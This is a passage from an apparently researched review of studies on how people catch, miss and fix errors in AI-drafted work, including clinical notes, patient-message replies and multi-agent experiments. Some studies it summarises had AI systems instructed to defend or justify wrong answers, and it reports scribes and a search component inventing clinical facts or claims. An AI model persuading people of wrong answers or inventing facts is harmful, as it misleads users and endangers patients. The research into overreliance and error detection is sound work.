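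The interface change raised the median time for all eight decisions from two minutes to five among students who did not simply accept every suggestion. That is roughly three extra minutes for each flawed suggestion kept out, which seems little for a grant application but a lot for a routine email.

Many of the written reasons had little substance. Students accepted flawed suggestions because "extra evidence always nice" or "it's reasonable", and some rejected all four flawed ones with the same phrase, "Not really necessary". But most students who rejected the suggestion that misinterpreted possible results identified the faulty logic. The requirement may have worked partly by prompting thought and partly by slowing people down. The experiment can't separate these effects, and it covered only one class. People who have to give reasons every day might soon enter stock answers without reading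 the suggestions.

This result looks like the opposite of Beck and colleagues' because the students had to write something whatever they decided, whereas the workers checking emissions figures had to type only when they rejected one. Requiring extra effort for only one option pushes people towards the other, so the workers missed more errors. Many commercial writing assistants encourage people to accept suggestions by listing them and offering to apply them all at once. In an additional group of 62 students who had this accept-all option, 32% used it.

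The wording of the question may matter too. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people plans and drafts written by GPT-4o for five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step, and the drafts followed those plans. After a first look, one group had to pick a step and identify the assumptions behind it. Another had to pick the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both exercises, and a control group only clicked "Proceed". Everyone then wrote feedback on the plan and draft, and the researchers counted feedback that missed the planted error as overreliance.

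Overreliance was lowest in the group asked about assumptions and highest in the what-if group, and the difference between the two was significant. This may be because looking for assumptions means questioning the plan itself, while imagining a failed step can leave the rest of the plan unexamined. But neither group differed significantly from the people who had no exercise, so this comparison doesn't show that either question is better than none.

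A second analysis, which adjusts for the tasks and for participants' traits, reverses the first result, with the odds of accurate feedback in the assumptions group less than half those in the control group. It also makes the tasks with planted errors look easier than the others, although people did worse on them. Both reversals would make sense if the second analysis had accidentally counted inaccurate feedback as accurate. In that case, it would be evidence that asking the assumptions question works better than asking no question. As published, the two analyses contradict each other, so designers shouldn't rely heavily on either.

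The side effects were small, with no significant differences between groups in how often they faulted a sound draft or how demanding they found the tasks. Participants rated the combination of both exercises as the most helpful even though it did not measurably reduce overreliance, so asking users which version they like is evidently a poor way to choose one.

### Evidence beside the answer

A quicker check is worth making for smaller risks. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested three ways to support checking. Their 162 participants judged facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles on threatened animals, such as where a study took place and what it found. About 30% of the facts were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three paragraphs that a search program ranked as most similar to the AI's answer, and the third had an explanation written by a language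 model. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the reported average accuracy and acceptance rates.

| Support | Seconds per check | Judgements correct | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 | 86% | 26% | 9% |
| Three passages | 33 | 83% | 19% | 16% |
| Model's explanation | 25 | 81% | 60% | 2% |

The differences in overall accuracy are not significant, so a manager who looked only at speed and accuracy would choose the explanation. But in a set of 100 answers, the explanation would leave about 18 errors, compared with 8 for the full article and 6 for the passages. However, people who used the passages would reject about 11 of the 70 right answers, and someone would have to look those up again.

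Irons and colleagues gave explanations a hard test. They told participants that a different AI would check each answer and say whether it was correct, but they had instructed that AI to justify the answer. It usually did, though it sometimes objected. An AI asked to present evidence on both sides might have misled fewer participants.

For answers that listed or summarised several points, people did best with the full article, though its lead over short passages was not statistically significant. Readers can use a three-paragraph passage to check whether a summary's statements are true, but not whether the summary leaves out something from the rest of the article.

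Many AI products support their answers with a link to a source. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) had 308 people answer eight obscure yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Each question came with an AI answer, and half of these answers were wrong. The researchers varied whether the answer included an explanation, links, both or neither. Explanations made people agree with the AI more often whether it was right or wrong. Links made them agree more often when it was right and less often when it was wrong.

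In an earlier round of the research, 16 people used ChatGPT, and sources sometimes helped them catch its errors. One question involved placing a grain of rice on the first square of a Go board and doubling the number on each following square. ChatGPT assumed the wrong board size, and one participant accepted its answer before opening a source and discovering the mistake. In 11 cases, participants reached the right answer although ChatGPT had given a wrong one, and in seven of these they had checked sources. But in four of the 30 cases where people looked at sources, they still ended up with ChatGPT's wrong answer. Some links were broken or irrelevant, and ChatGPT often gave none until participants asked.

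### Why explanations make wrong answers convincing

A good explanation from a person is usually evidence that the person knows the subject. A receptionist who has misremembered an appointment will often hesitate when asked why it is on that day. A language model can write fluent reasons for a wrong date as easily as for the right one, so its explanation is much weaker evidence that the answer is correct.

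Suppose 80% of a system's answers are right, and it produces a convincing explanation for 95% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an answer with a convincing explanation is right is:

*0.8 × 0.95 / (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.90) = 81%*

The explanation should therefore raise the reader's confidence by only one percentage point. Suppose she instead treats the system like a human expert who could defend only 30% of wrong answers convincingly. Replacing 0.90 with 0.30 raises her confidence to 93%, although the explanation contains almost no evidence that the answer is right.

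People tend to prefer longer, more detailed explanations but often can't judge the details without looking them up. A model's explanation also supports its answer without necessarily describing how the model reached it, so the actual source of a mistake may not appear in the explanation.

Contradictions are an exception, because a reader can notice them without knowing the subject. ChatGPT told one participant that Paris had hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo, and also that both had hosted them twice. In the larger experiment, Kim and colleagues found that people followed wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself. Only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions, and the researchers had not planted them, so something else about those three questions might have made people doubtful. If a model contradicted itself less often,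 readers would have fewer hints that its wrong answers were wrong.

Specialists might get more from an explanation, since they can compare it with what they know and see. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues tested this with 101 American radiologists and 20 real cases with scans (*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, 2026). A control group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's output as a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

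| Format | Radiologists' gain over no AI | AI's own accuracy | Wrong diagnoses followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 5.0 points (not significant) | 75% | 25% to 31% |
| List of five | 2.5 points (not significant) | 65% (first choice) | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 12.2 points | 80% | 30% |

The ranges in the last column depend on whether the accompanying explanation was correct. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often when they saw the reasoning as when they saw the diagnosis alone, so the table gives little support to Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that the reasoning helped radiologists recognise the AI's mistakes.

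A simpler explanation is that GPT-4 was right more often when it wrote out its reasoning. It solved one more of the 20 cases than when it gave only a diagnosis, which could account for up to five of the seven points between those two groups of radiologists. When the researchers kept only the cases on which the AI was equally right or wrong in every format, the advantage of step-by-step reasoning disappeared, but this restriction also removed many of the informative cases. The advantage remained in another analysis, which adjusted for whether the AI was correct. The format may therefore help, but by an unknown amount.

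The list of five looks riskier. A list of several possibilities can seem complete, so a doctor may not think of a sixth. However, some of the radiologists who gave the AI's wrong first choice would no doubt have given it without the AI, and the group shown the list saw more wrong first choices.

### Automated second review

An automated reviewer adds another chance to catch an error. In Litvak's test on psychology papers, the best system caught 71 of the 100 planted errors, and all the systems together caught 93. Those numbers depend on how hard he made the errors to find. The models found his first set too easily, so he made the next ones subtler.

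GPT-5.5, the best system in the test, cost about 30 cents per paper. It made 512 comments on the ten papers, about 51 each, and roughly seven per paper matched a planted error. The others might point to real weaknesses in the original papers or might be false alarms; Litvak did not count the false alarms. If an author needs two minutes to assess each comment, one paper takes more than an hour and a half, so much of the work of checking has moved from finding errors to sorting comments.

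Pooling several systems increases the number of comments. The 11 systems made about 3,600 in total, many of them presumably duplicates. Refine.ink, a commercial reviewing service, caught fewer errors than GPT-5.5 and cost about $50 per paper, but it found the most errors that the best model had missed. Running the same model three times found no additional errors.

Seven of the 100 errors went undetected by all 11 systems. If the systems had missed errors independently, the chance of all 11 missing a particular one would have been about 1 in 6,500, so they must share a weakness, in this case in detecting deleted information. For example, Litvak had removed from one paper the details of its preregistration (a public record of the planned study) and the statement that the authors had reported all their measures. No system flagged either deletion. A checklist of what a paper has to contain would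 probably help more than a twelfth similar system.

People may also read less carefully once they know that a machine has reviewed the work. The test included no authors or editors, so it can't show whether this happens. Adding a second crew member didn't help the students in Skitka's flight simulator, so two reviewers may not catch as many errors together as their separate records suggest.

### From better detection to a better product

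*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) describes a display that breaks an AI's answers and its source papers into individual claims. The display marks unsupported claims in the answer and lists relevant source claims that the answer omits. It is one of the few designs aimed directly at omissions. Twenty-six NASA researchers used it to edit an AI-written text about missions to Mars, and edited another text with ordinary links to the sources.

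The researchers trusted the AI less when they used the new display (3.7 out of 7, compared with 4.2), but they did not edit its text measurably more. On a scale where 1 means an unchanged draft, the finished texts scored 0.75 with the display and 0.73 without it. The researchers also rated the display less usable. They were supposed to spend about 20 minutes on each task, and learning a crowded new screen may have taken time away from editing.

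Martin-Boyle and colleagues used the similarity score to measure how much of the finished text came from the AI. The score can't show how many of the AI's errors remained or whether people corrected the ones that mattered. Changing a crew size from 36 to 50 alters one word, while polishing a paragraph can alter dozens.

The software behind the display also makes mistakes. In tests against two existing collections of scientific claims, it recovered 62% of the listed claims in one and 88% in the other. The 62% probably understates its ability, because another language model had compiled that list. Still, if the software misses a claim in the source papers, the display can't warn an editor that the AI's answer omits it.

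Of the other experiments, those on medical questions, yes-or-no questions and radiology cases scored people's final answers, which were the whole work product in those tasks. The classroom experiment followed flawed suggestions until students decided whether to put them in the text. Irons and colleagues only asked people to mark answers as right or wrong, and Ghosh and colleagues scored written feedback on a draft that nobody corrected. Litvak tested detection by machines alone.

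Many errors that are detected may still go uncorrected. If a reviewing system finds 71 of 100 errors and the author properly fixes half of those, about 64 remain in the paper. Busy people may fix fewer than half, given how often the clinicians in Kenya ignored valid alerts.

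## Records of who introduced, caught and fixed each error

To find out whether people fix the errors they detect, researchers have to follow each error from its first appearance to the finished work. They can do this with a full record of the collaboration, including every instruction, AI output and edit. The finished work alone is a poor substitute for this record. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research on AI systems that write scientific papers, in which failures were often hard to detect from the papers alone and much easier from logs and code.

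### Coding an error's history

Suppose the clinic has such a record of the reply to the patient with the sore knee. In this version of events, the doctor's instruction names warfarin by mistake, and the system points out that the chart lists apixaban. For each error, a coder (a person or a language model) would:

1. Identify the error by checking every version of the reply, not just the last one, against the patient's letter, the chart and the calendar.
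2. Find its first appearance. An omission first appears in the earliest draft that should have contained the missing point.
3. Follow it through each later version and note whether it is the same, reworded, repaired or gone.
4. Record who noticed it, who changed it and whether the change worked.

| Error | First appears in | Caught by | Fixed by | In the sent letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ibuprofen is fine with food | AI draft | Doctor | Doctor | No |
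| Warfarin instead of apixaban | Doctor's instruction | AI | Doctor | No |
| Appointment on the 14th | AI draft | Nobody | Nobody | Yes |
| Black stools not mentioned | AI draft | Nobody | Nobody | Yes |
| Paracetamol six times a day | Doctor's edit | Nobody | Nobody | Yes |

Someone with only the sent letter could find the last three errors but not their authors, and would never learn of the first two.

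The coder also needs rules for awkward cases. *CoLFA* (2026), a method for finding the step at which a group of AI agents went wrong, assesses each action against the information available at the time and separates introducing an error from passing it on. If the clinic moved the appointment to the 24th after the AI wrote its draft, the draft was right at the time, and the error begins when the doctor sends the old date. Quotations make such judgements easier to check. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 programming sessions, requires at least one quotation for every episode it labels. It also records what the developer wanted, what the AI did instead, how the developer corrected it and what the developer lost as a result.

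### One scientist and a team of AI agents

Luthra and colleagues recorded three sessions at a synchrotron, an intense X-ray source, at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York. One scientist directed a lead agent and four specialist agents, which ran the instrument, analysed the data, chose where to measure next and reported the results. All five agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Afterwards, a newer Claude model searched the transcripts for corrections. It linked each one to the original wrong claim, the message in which someone first caught it and the message reporting the fix. A link counted only if two of three automated verifiers agreed on it.

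| | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrections | 87 | 162 | 143 |
| Lead agent introduced the error | 61% | 45% | 45% |
| A specialist agent introduced it | 28% | 40% | 40% |
| The scientist introduced it | 6% | 6% | 5% |
| No message introducing it | 6% | 10% | 10% |
| The scientist caught it | 20% | 9% | 18% |
| Two or more participants involved | 61% | 68% | 59% |

The scientist introduced few errors but also wrote little. Over the three sessions, the scientist made about 3 errors per 100 messages, the lead agent 6 and the specialists 22. But relative to length of text, the scientist had the highest error rate, because the agents wrote several hundred times as much. Neither rate fairly measures how careful each was, since the scientist mostly typed questions and instructions while the agents also wrote code and reports.

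The scientist's errors were mostly slips and rough estimates, such as naming the wrong data folder, giving a value off by a factor of ten, or saying that no data existed yet when the files were already on disk. An agent could usually catch them by checking a file or a calibration measurement. The agents' errors included faulty programs whose output looked normal. In one case, the scientist asked for a minimum distance of 0.01 mm between measurements, and the lead agent confirmed the setting without checking its effect. The scientist then noticed on a plot that the points still lay on a 0.05 mm grid, and a specialist agent corrected the program.

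The scientist caught 19%, 9% and 21% of the agents' errors in the three sessions. Agents caught most of the rest, and sometimes an agent caught its own error. In the second session, the lead agent had a smaller working memory, which the software had to condense 21 times, and the specialists caught 43 of its 73 errors. Luthra and colleagues suggest that this may explain the scientist's smaller share.

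Between 32% and 41% of the corrections only had to change a mistaken belief, so they required no repair. Of the 246 corrections that required a repair, all but 12 have a message reporting the fix. Detected errors therefore seem to have gone unrepaired much less often here than in the Kenyan clinics, although a message reporting a fix doesn't prove that it worked.

A human annotator confirmed 18 of 21 sampled correction histories, including who did what, and two OpenAI models confirmed 84% and 79% of all 392. Among the histories that both models confirmed, the share involving several participants was almost the same as in the full set. But the results come from one scientist at one instrument, and another scientist might catch far more or far fewer errors.

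### Who set the goal

Some errors start with the instructions. Suppose an AI asks a doctor whether she wants a short reply, and she answers "under 80 words", which leaves no room for the warning about black stools. The doctor set the limit, but the AI first suggested a short reply.

Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026), in *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, developed a method called CoTrace to measure such contributions. Language models divide a conversation into small actions and extract the *requirements*, conditions that the result either meets or fails. They track who creates, revises or deletes each requirement. They then score each action's influence on it, with 4 or 5 for direct influence, 1 to 3 for indirect influence and 0 for none:

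*Speaker's contribution to a requirement = sum of the influence scores of that speaker's actions*

If the doctor's "under 80 words" scores 5 and the AI's question scores 2, the doctor contributed 5/7 (71%) of the length limit.

In 638 real conversations, people did 75% to 89% of the goal shaping, and the AI systems did 96% to 99% of the work of carrying the goals out. The systems rarely set the overall aim but often supplied details, creating 33% of the requirements in academic writing and 47% in data analysis. A log of edits to the text would not show this kind of influence.

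One of the researchers checked samples of the labels by hand and judged 92% to 97% of them valid, depending on the step. To see how much labelling errors could affect the findings, the team corrupted up to 30% of the labels at random, in 300 simulated trials at each error rate. Three of the four main findings held in every trial, including that people dominate goal shaping. The fourth, that the AI increasingly influences people's own requirements as a conversation goes on, held in 86% of trials at the highest error rate.

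In the simulation, random labelling errors partly cancelled out, but real ones can be biased in one direction. The manual check found nine mistakes about influence, six of which credited the wrong party. In some cases, the judging model credited the user with detailed requirements that the AI had derived from a broad request. The share of requirements traced to the AI's messages also depended on the judging model, at 37% for GPT-5.2 and 77% for a small Llama model.

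### Tracing errors back through a chain

An error may pass through several AI systems before a person sees it. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that search the web and write long reports with citations. In a typical design, a search component summarises web pages, researcher agents turn the summaries into notes, and an orchestrator writes the report.

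Tracing starts with a faulty sentence in the report and checks it against the material the orchestrator received. If that material doesn't support the sentence, or the orchestrator handled the citations wrongly, the error started with the orchestrator. Otherwise, the method finds the passage the orchestrator relied on and applies the same test to the agent that wrote it. It continues until it finds an error or reaches an original document. It sorts errors into unsupported claims, reliance on uncited material, missing citations and incomplete citations.

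In one case, a search summary contained a fabricated claim that the US Space Force had committed to putting tracking data into shared databases. The researcher agent repeated the claim and attached links to real articles, and the orchestrator shortened it to "plans to integrate tracking data". Both represented their input faithfully, so the method traced the error to the search component.

In Nvidia's AI-Q system, tracing attributed 84.7% of the errors in final reports to the orchestrator. Yet in a sample of each agent's output, 31% of the orchestrator's sentences and 71% of the researcher agents' contained mistakes. Many of the researchers' mistakes never reach the report, which the orchestrator writes. The tracing rule may also exaggerate the orchestrator's share, because it works backward from the report and stops at the first faulty agent. If a researcher agent invents a claim and the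 orchestrator then drops its citation, the rule attributes the error only to the orchestrator. About 70% of the orchestrator's errors concerned citations, so the 84.7% figure is weak evidence of who introduces false statements.

The same procedure could follow an error from a recorded consultation through an AI summary into a doctor's letter, but it would also need to record separately when someone who was supposed to check for errors missed one. Otherwise, a doctor who faithfully copies a wrong date from the summary would simply pass the test, even if she was supposed to check the summary.

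Hirsch and colleagues had people classify 50 sentences from AI-Q, and the automated labels matched their classifications 76% of the time. The labels are reliable enough to show a developer which agent needs work, but not to settle who is to blame for a particular sentence.

### Copying, pasting and overreliance

A log of clicks and keystrokes also shows how people handled the output, which may help explain why they missed an error. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave 77 people a GPT-4 chatbot with planted errors. Participants ranked survival equipment, summarised an article and planned a trip to Copenhagen while a browser extension recorded their actions. The researchers grouped similar 10- to 60-second stretches of activity and compared the groups by how much the planted errors had affected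 the finished work.

In the trip task, periods typical of high overreliance contained five or six copy-and-paste actions a minute, often of whole paragraphs that people left unedited. Periods typical of low overreliance contained one to three, and people sometimes edited the pasted text. People who relied less also tended to read the task before turning to the chatbot. In the ranking task, some people who relied heavily on the chatbot went back to it for each item, while others paused, questioned its answer and then accepted it. One participant said of such a discussion that "it convinced me". That participant had not overlooked the error, so highlighting the doubtful passage might not have helped.

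The link with pasting is partly built into the measure, since someone who pastes more of a flawed itinerary will usually keep more of its errors. The chatbot was also instructed to defend its errors, which may have made questioning it less useful than usual. Each task had a 15-minute limit, and time pressure could have caused both the pasting and the missed errors. Liu and colleagues had too little data to build a model that predicts overreliance, so an employer who used pasting to identify careless staff would be going well beyond the evidence.

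### Uncaught errors and uncertain authors

The X-ray study counted only errors that someone caught, so it can't give a survival rate. In the third session, the scientist caught 26 of the 121 known agent errors, or 21%. If outside graders found another 79 agent errors, the share would fall to 13%. The graders would need the original data as well as the transcripts, because an error that everyone missed at the time may look normal in the transcripts.

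Using AI judges to find the source of errors is cheaper but less reliable. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, asked three general-purpose models to find the error planted in each of 311 runs of an agent playing a text game, and each model found it in only 56% to 59% of runs. Models trained on the correct answers found nearly all the errors, but partly by learning that the agent's written reasoning stopped at the planted error. When the researchers added plausible reasoning after that point, the trained models' accuracy fell by 31 to 99 percentage points. A judge that does well on planted errors may therefore be much worse at finding natural ones.

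Models are better at identifying which agent caused an error than the exact step where it occurred. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports one test in which a model asked directly named the right agent 53% of the time and the right step 19% of the time. A table of who introduced errors may therefore be more reliable than the histories of individual errors it is based on.

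Sometimes there is no single right answer about which step caused an error. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts independently marked the steps that caused AI agents to fail, and they disagreed in up to about 60% of cases. For example, a doctor might ask an AI for "the usual advice on painkillers", and the AI might recommend ibuprofen without checking the patient's other medicines. One expert could blame the vague request, while another could blame the unsafe assumption. The paper records the share of experts who blame each step, which preserves such disagreements.

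People can also agree on what happened but disagree about responsibility. Kim, Mindel and colleagues had two graduate students review how students had used AI for an assignment. The reviewers saw broadly similar patterns of use, but one reviewer gave one student's work a mark of 0 and the other left the mark at 100.

A log also omits thinking that leaves no text. One CoTrace participant objected that the analysis did not count the mental work of choosing among the AI's suggestions. A log also cannot show what the person would have done alone, although Liu and colleagues could estimate this in the ranking task because everyone also ranked a set of items without the chatbot.

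## Clinical drafts compared with the versions clinicians signed or sent

Researchers can check both a draft and the version the clinician signed against independent evidence, such as a recording, even without a log of every keystroke.

In *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*, Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018) compared drafts with signed notes for an older technology, speech recognition. They collected 217 notes that 144 physicians in Massachusetts and Colorado had dictated in 2016. Software turned each dictation into text, a professional transcriptionist corrected it, and the physician reviewed and signed the result. The researchers counted the errors at each stage by checking the text against their own careful transcript of the recording.

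| | Raw software output | After the transcriptionist | Signed by the physician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors per 100 words | 7.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Notes with any error | 96.3% | 58.1% | 42.4% |
| Clinically significant errors | 468 | 41 | 21 |
| Notes with a clinically significant error | 63.6% | 14.7% | 7.8% |

An error counted as clinically significant if it could plausibly change how someone interpreted the note and so affect the patient's care, including indirectly through billing or a lawsuit.

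A rate of 0.3% sounds negligible, but the average dictation was 507 words long, so the signed notes averaged 1.5 errors each. If errors fell on words at random, the share of notes with at least one would be:

*1 − (1 − 0.003)^507 = 78%*

The actual share was lower, at 42.4%, because all 328 errors were clustered in 92 notes. For clinically significant errors, which affected about one word in 5,000, the same formula gives 9%, close to the observed 7.8%.

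At most 4% of the software's errors survived into the signed notes, since the software made 8,161 errors and the signed notes contained 328, some of which people had introduced. Transcriptionists did most of the correcting. The physicians' review reduced the remaining errors by 29%, from 461 to 328, and the clinically significant ones by about half. *For the record* cites the fall from 63.6% to 7.8% as evidence that human review makes a difference. It does, but no transcriptionist corrects an AI scribe's draft before the clinician sees it. Both hospital groups have since moved mainly to dictation that physicians correct themselves, according to the project's final report, Zhou's *NLP to Improve Accuracy and Quality of Dictated Medical Documents*. Physicians might remove a larger share of errors from raw text, where more of them are obvious, but they would also have far more to find.

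Some physicians appear to have signed notes without reading them carefully. Transcriptionists mark inaudible words with a conspicuous blank for the physician to fill in, and 16 signed notes still had one. In three of those, the missing word was clinically significant. Another signed note contained "grown mass" instead of "groin mass." In one case the software dropped "as needed" from an instruction to take oxycodone, an opioid, every four hours, and neither the transcriptionist nor the physician put it back.

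### Errors in drafts by AI scribes

An AI scribe also decides what goes in the note, so it can omit or invent things as well as mishear them. In August 2026, *One note in three* audited 565 notes that three commercial scribes had written from the same 142 consultations, and found at least one verified failure in 177 of them (31.3%). A suspected error counted as verified if a panel of AI models instructed to refute it did not refute it.

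Many failures concerned medicines and allergies. One note recorded half the prescribed dose of paracetamol. Two of the products recorded physical examination findings for telephone consultations. When a patient's name was inaudible, one scribe wrote "Gemzar", a chemotherapy drug. The products had no access to a patient record, and a scribe with access would have less need to guess names. Excluding the invented identities and dates, 24.8% of notes had a failure.

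The share also depends heavily on how strict the reviewer is. In a sample of 115 notes, the panel flagged 27.8%. When one of its models reviewed the same suspected errors under a more lenient instruction, to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected, it flagged 96.5%. Clinicians seem to lean towards the lenient standard. A physician on the research team upheld 20 of 21 verified failures and an outside clinician upheld 12 of 12, but they also judged all 13 rejected errors they saw to be genuine.

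All these figures describe drafts that no clinician edited or signed, and the consultations were simulated, scripted or taken from existing research collections. If clinicians fully corrected nine out of ten flawed drafts, about 3% of signed notes would contain one of these failures. If they corrected half, about 16% would. The audit can't show which correction rate is more realistic. The rate also matters to regulators because, as *One note in three* explains, a scribe that summarises consultations for a clinician to review does not count as a medical device in Great Britain, and that classification relies on the review.

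### What clinicians change

Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, report a pilot in which 31 physicians at UC Davis Health in California used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes in the summer of 2024. The vendor supplied editing data for 960 of them. Physicians changed a median of 9.0% of the words, with individual averages ranging from 1.9% to 69.3%, and left 14.9% of the notes unedited.

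The physicians also rated 356 of their own drafts. They reported accidental omissions in 18%, invented information in 11.5%, and information from the visit that was wrong or attributed to the wrong person in 9.3%. In 19 drafts (5.3%), they found an error they thought could cause serious harm if uncorrected, such as a wrong dose or a false statement that the patient had diabetes.

These ratings, like the cardiologists' reports of AMIE's hallucinations, leave out the errors the physician overlooked, which are the most likely to stay in the signed note. The physicians presumably corrected the 19 dangerous drafts, but Taylor and colleagues did not report whether they did.

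*What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) classified 713 edited passages from 200 notes by 73 clinicians at UC Irvine Health, also in California. Many edits fell into more than one category.

| Subject of the edit | Share of edited passages |
|---|---|
| Tests, procedures and orders | 40.0% |
| Symptoms | 30.3% |
| Medicines | 27.3% |
| Diagnoses | 25.9% |
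| Past medical history | 18.9% |
| Plain or technical wording | 7.2% |
| Degree of certainty | 4.1% |

Clinicians evidently changed content as well as wording. One changed "Keppra one pump" twice a day to "Keppra 500 mg" twice a day (Keppra is an epilepsy drug). But the percentages are shares of edits, so they do not measure how often scribes made errors. A quarter of the edits could concern diagnoses whether scribes got diagnoses wrong often or hardly ever. The sample also excluded notes that clinicians had not edited, where overlooked errors would be easiest to isolate.

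Many edits had little to do with mistakes. For *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (2026), the same team interviewed 30 clinicians about why they change drafts. Seventeen mentioned protecting the accuracy of the record, but more mentioned the detail their specialty needs (25), billing and legal requirements (25), or making the note professional and quick to read (26). One had learned to write "low suspicion for lupus" instead of "it's not lupus" for legal protection. Another complained that the AI writes "black stool" where a doctor would write that the patient "denies melena", using the medical term for black stool. Others described real errors, including a draft that attributed a spouse's transplant history to the patient.

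Suppose a draft gives a dose of 10 mg and the signed note gives 20 mg. The clinician may have corrected the scribe, made a mistake, or changed the prescription after the visit, and the two texts alone don't show which happened. A recording would help distinguish the first two, and the prescription might reveal the third. If both versions give 10 mg, comparing them doesn't show whether 10 mg is right. Zhou and colleagues used the original audio to count surviving errors, which studies with only the draft and the final note can't do.

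### Used and discarded message drafts

Clinicians have to produce a note after each visit, but they can ignore an AI-drafted reply to a patient's message and write their own. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in live pilots used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those they used.

*Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) compared used and discarded drafts at Stanford Health Care. An AI checker examined 1,570 drafts for errors, using clinicians' past replies to similar messages as a reference.

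| | Used | Discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts | 132 | 1,438 |
| Errors the checker found | 36 | 989 |
| Errors per draft | 0.27 | 0.69 |

The 132 drafts that clinicians used contained 36 errors, whereas 132 drafts picked at random would have contained about 86. Choosing among drafts therefore kept out roughly 50 errors before any editing. Someone who studied only the used drafts would find the system fairly accurate and might credit careful editing for the low number of errors in the sent replies.

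Whether clinicians used a draft may have depended as much on the patient's message as on the draft. A request to move an appointment is easier for both the AI and the doctor to answer than a question about chest pain. If clinicians use drafts mainly for easy messages, the drafts they use will have fewer errors than the ones they don't, even if nobody has judged their quality. For the same reason, comparing replies that started from a draft with replies typed from scratch would make the drafts look better than they are.

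The errors that clinicians avoided were mostly easy to see. Incomplete answers were 8.0 percentage points less common in the used drafts, data from the wrong patient 2.4 points, and wrong names in the greeting 2.3 points. Some subtler errors were slightly more common in the used drafts. These included failing to escalate an urgent problem (1.1 points), departing from clinical guidelines (0.9), leaving out advice on when to seek help (0.4) and not considering other diagnoses (0.3).

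One would expect this pattern if people judge a draft by its surface, and it fits the simulation in which most physicians sent a reply that missed a child's ketoacidosis. But the 132 drafts contained only 36 errors, and even the largest of these increases amounts to fewer than two errors, so chance could easily explain them. The checker was also weakest on clinical judgement. In a validation set of 100 drafts, a physician found errors of clinical reasoning in 54 and the checker found them in 36, so it may have missed many subtle errors in both groups.

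Chen and colleagues counted errors only in the drafts, although they also had the replies that clinicians sent. The figure of 0.27 errors per draft therefore describes the drafts before editing, and the number of errors that reached patients could be much lower.

How often clinicians use AI drafts also depends on what counts as use. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025) followed 919 replies by 100 Dutch-speaking clinicians. The clinicians started from the AI's draft for 58% of the replies, but only 43% of those, or about a quarter of all replies, kept more than a tenth of its text. A reply that keeps almost none of the draft can contain few of its errors.

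### How much editing a draft would need

A team at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire estimated how much work editing would take without asking anyone to edit. Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, had language models draft replies to patients and compared each draft with a reply that a clinician had written independently. They assumed that the clinician would delete whatever was only in the draft and add whatever was only in the clinician's own reply. The score combines two shares:

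*Precision = share of the draft that could stay*

*Recall = share of the clinician's reply that the draft already covers*

*Score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)*

The best commercial model in the test, Gemini 2.5 Pro with instructions about what good replies contain, had an average precision of 0.20 and recall of 0.43. The clinician would have to delete 80% of a typical draft and still write 57% of the reply. The model's average score was 0.26, which Seegmiller and colleagues interpret as a 26% reduction in editing. A small open model they trained for the task scored 0.25.

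Clinicians' own replies also score low on this measure. When three clinicians answered the same 40 messages, one clinician's reply scored only 0.24 as a draft for another's. Low scores therefore largely reflect how differently clinicians answer the same message, and an entirely correct draft could score 0.2.

Some differences point to a weakness in the drafts. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, but models without special instructions or training did so in only 2% of drafts. Those models offered a medical assessment in 89% of drafts, compared with 34% of clinicians' replies. In an example from Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, a 32-year-old woman on an acid-reflux drug complained of constant nausea. The AI suggested adjusting her diet, while the physician asked whether she might be pregnant.

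The estimate also assumes that clinicians keep editing until the draft matches what they would have written. But when the Boston cancer specialists edited GPT-4's drafts, their edited replies were closer in content to the drafts than to their own earlier answers. Real editing may take much less work than the Dartmouth scores suggest, because clinicians keep content they would not have written themselves.

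Tim Burdick, a family doctor on the Dartmouth team, guesses that a draft would help substantially only if physicians had to change less than 30% of it. If they have to change 75%, he says, writing from scratch may take less time and energy. The team has not yet measured how long editing takes. If Burdick is right, a bad draft does the patient little harm when the doctor discards it, and the greater danger is a draft that is just good enough to keep but that the doctor has no time to correct properly.

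### Signed notes with and without AI

No published study appears to have compared the number of errors in signed notes that AI scribes drafted during real visits with the number in notes written without AI. The net effect of scribes on errors in medical records is therefore unknown.

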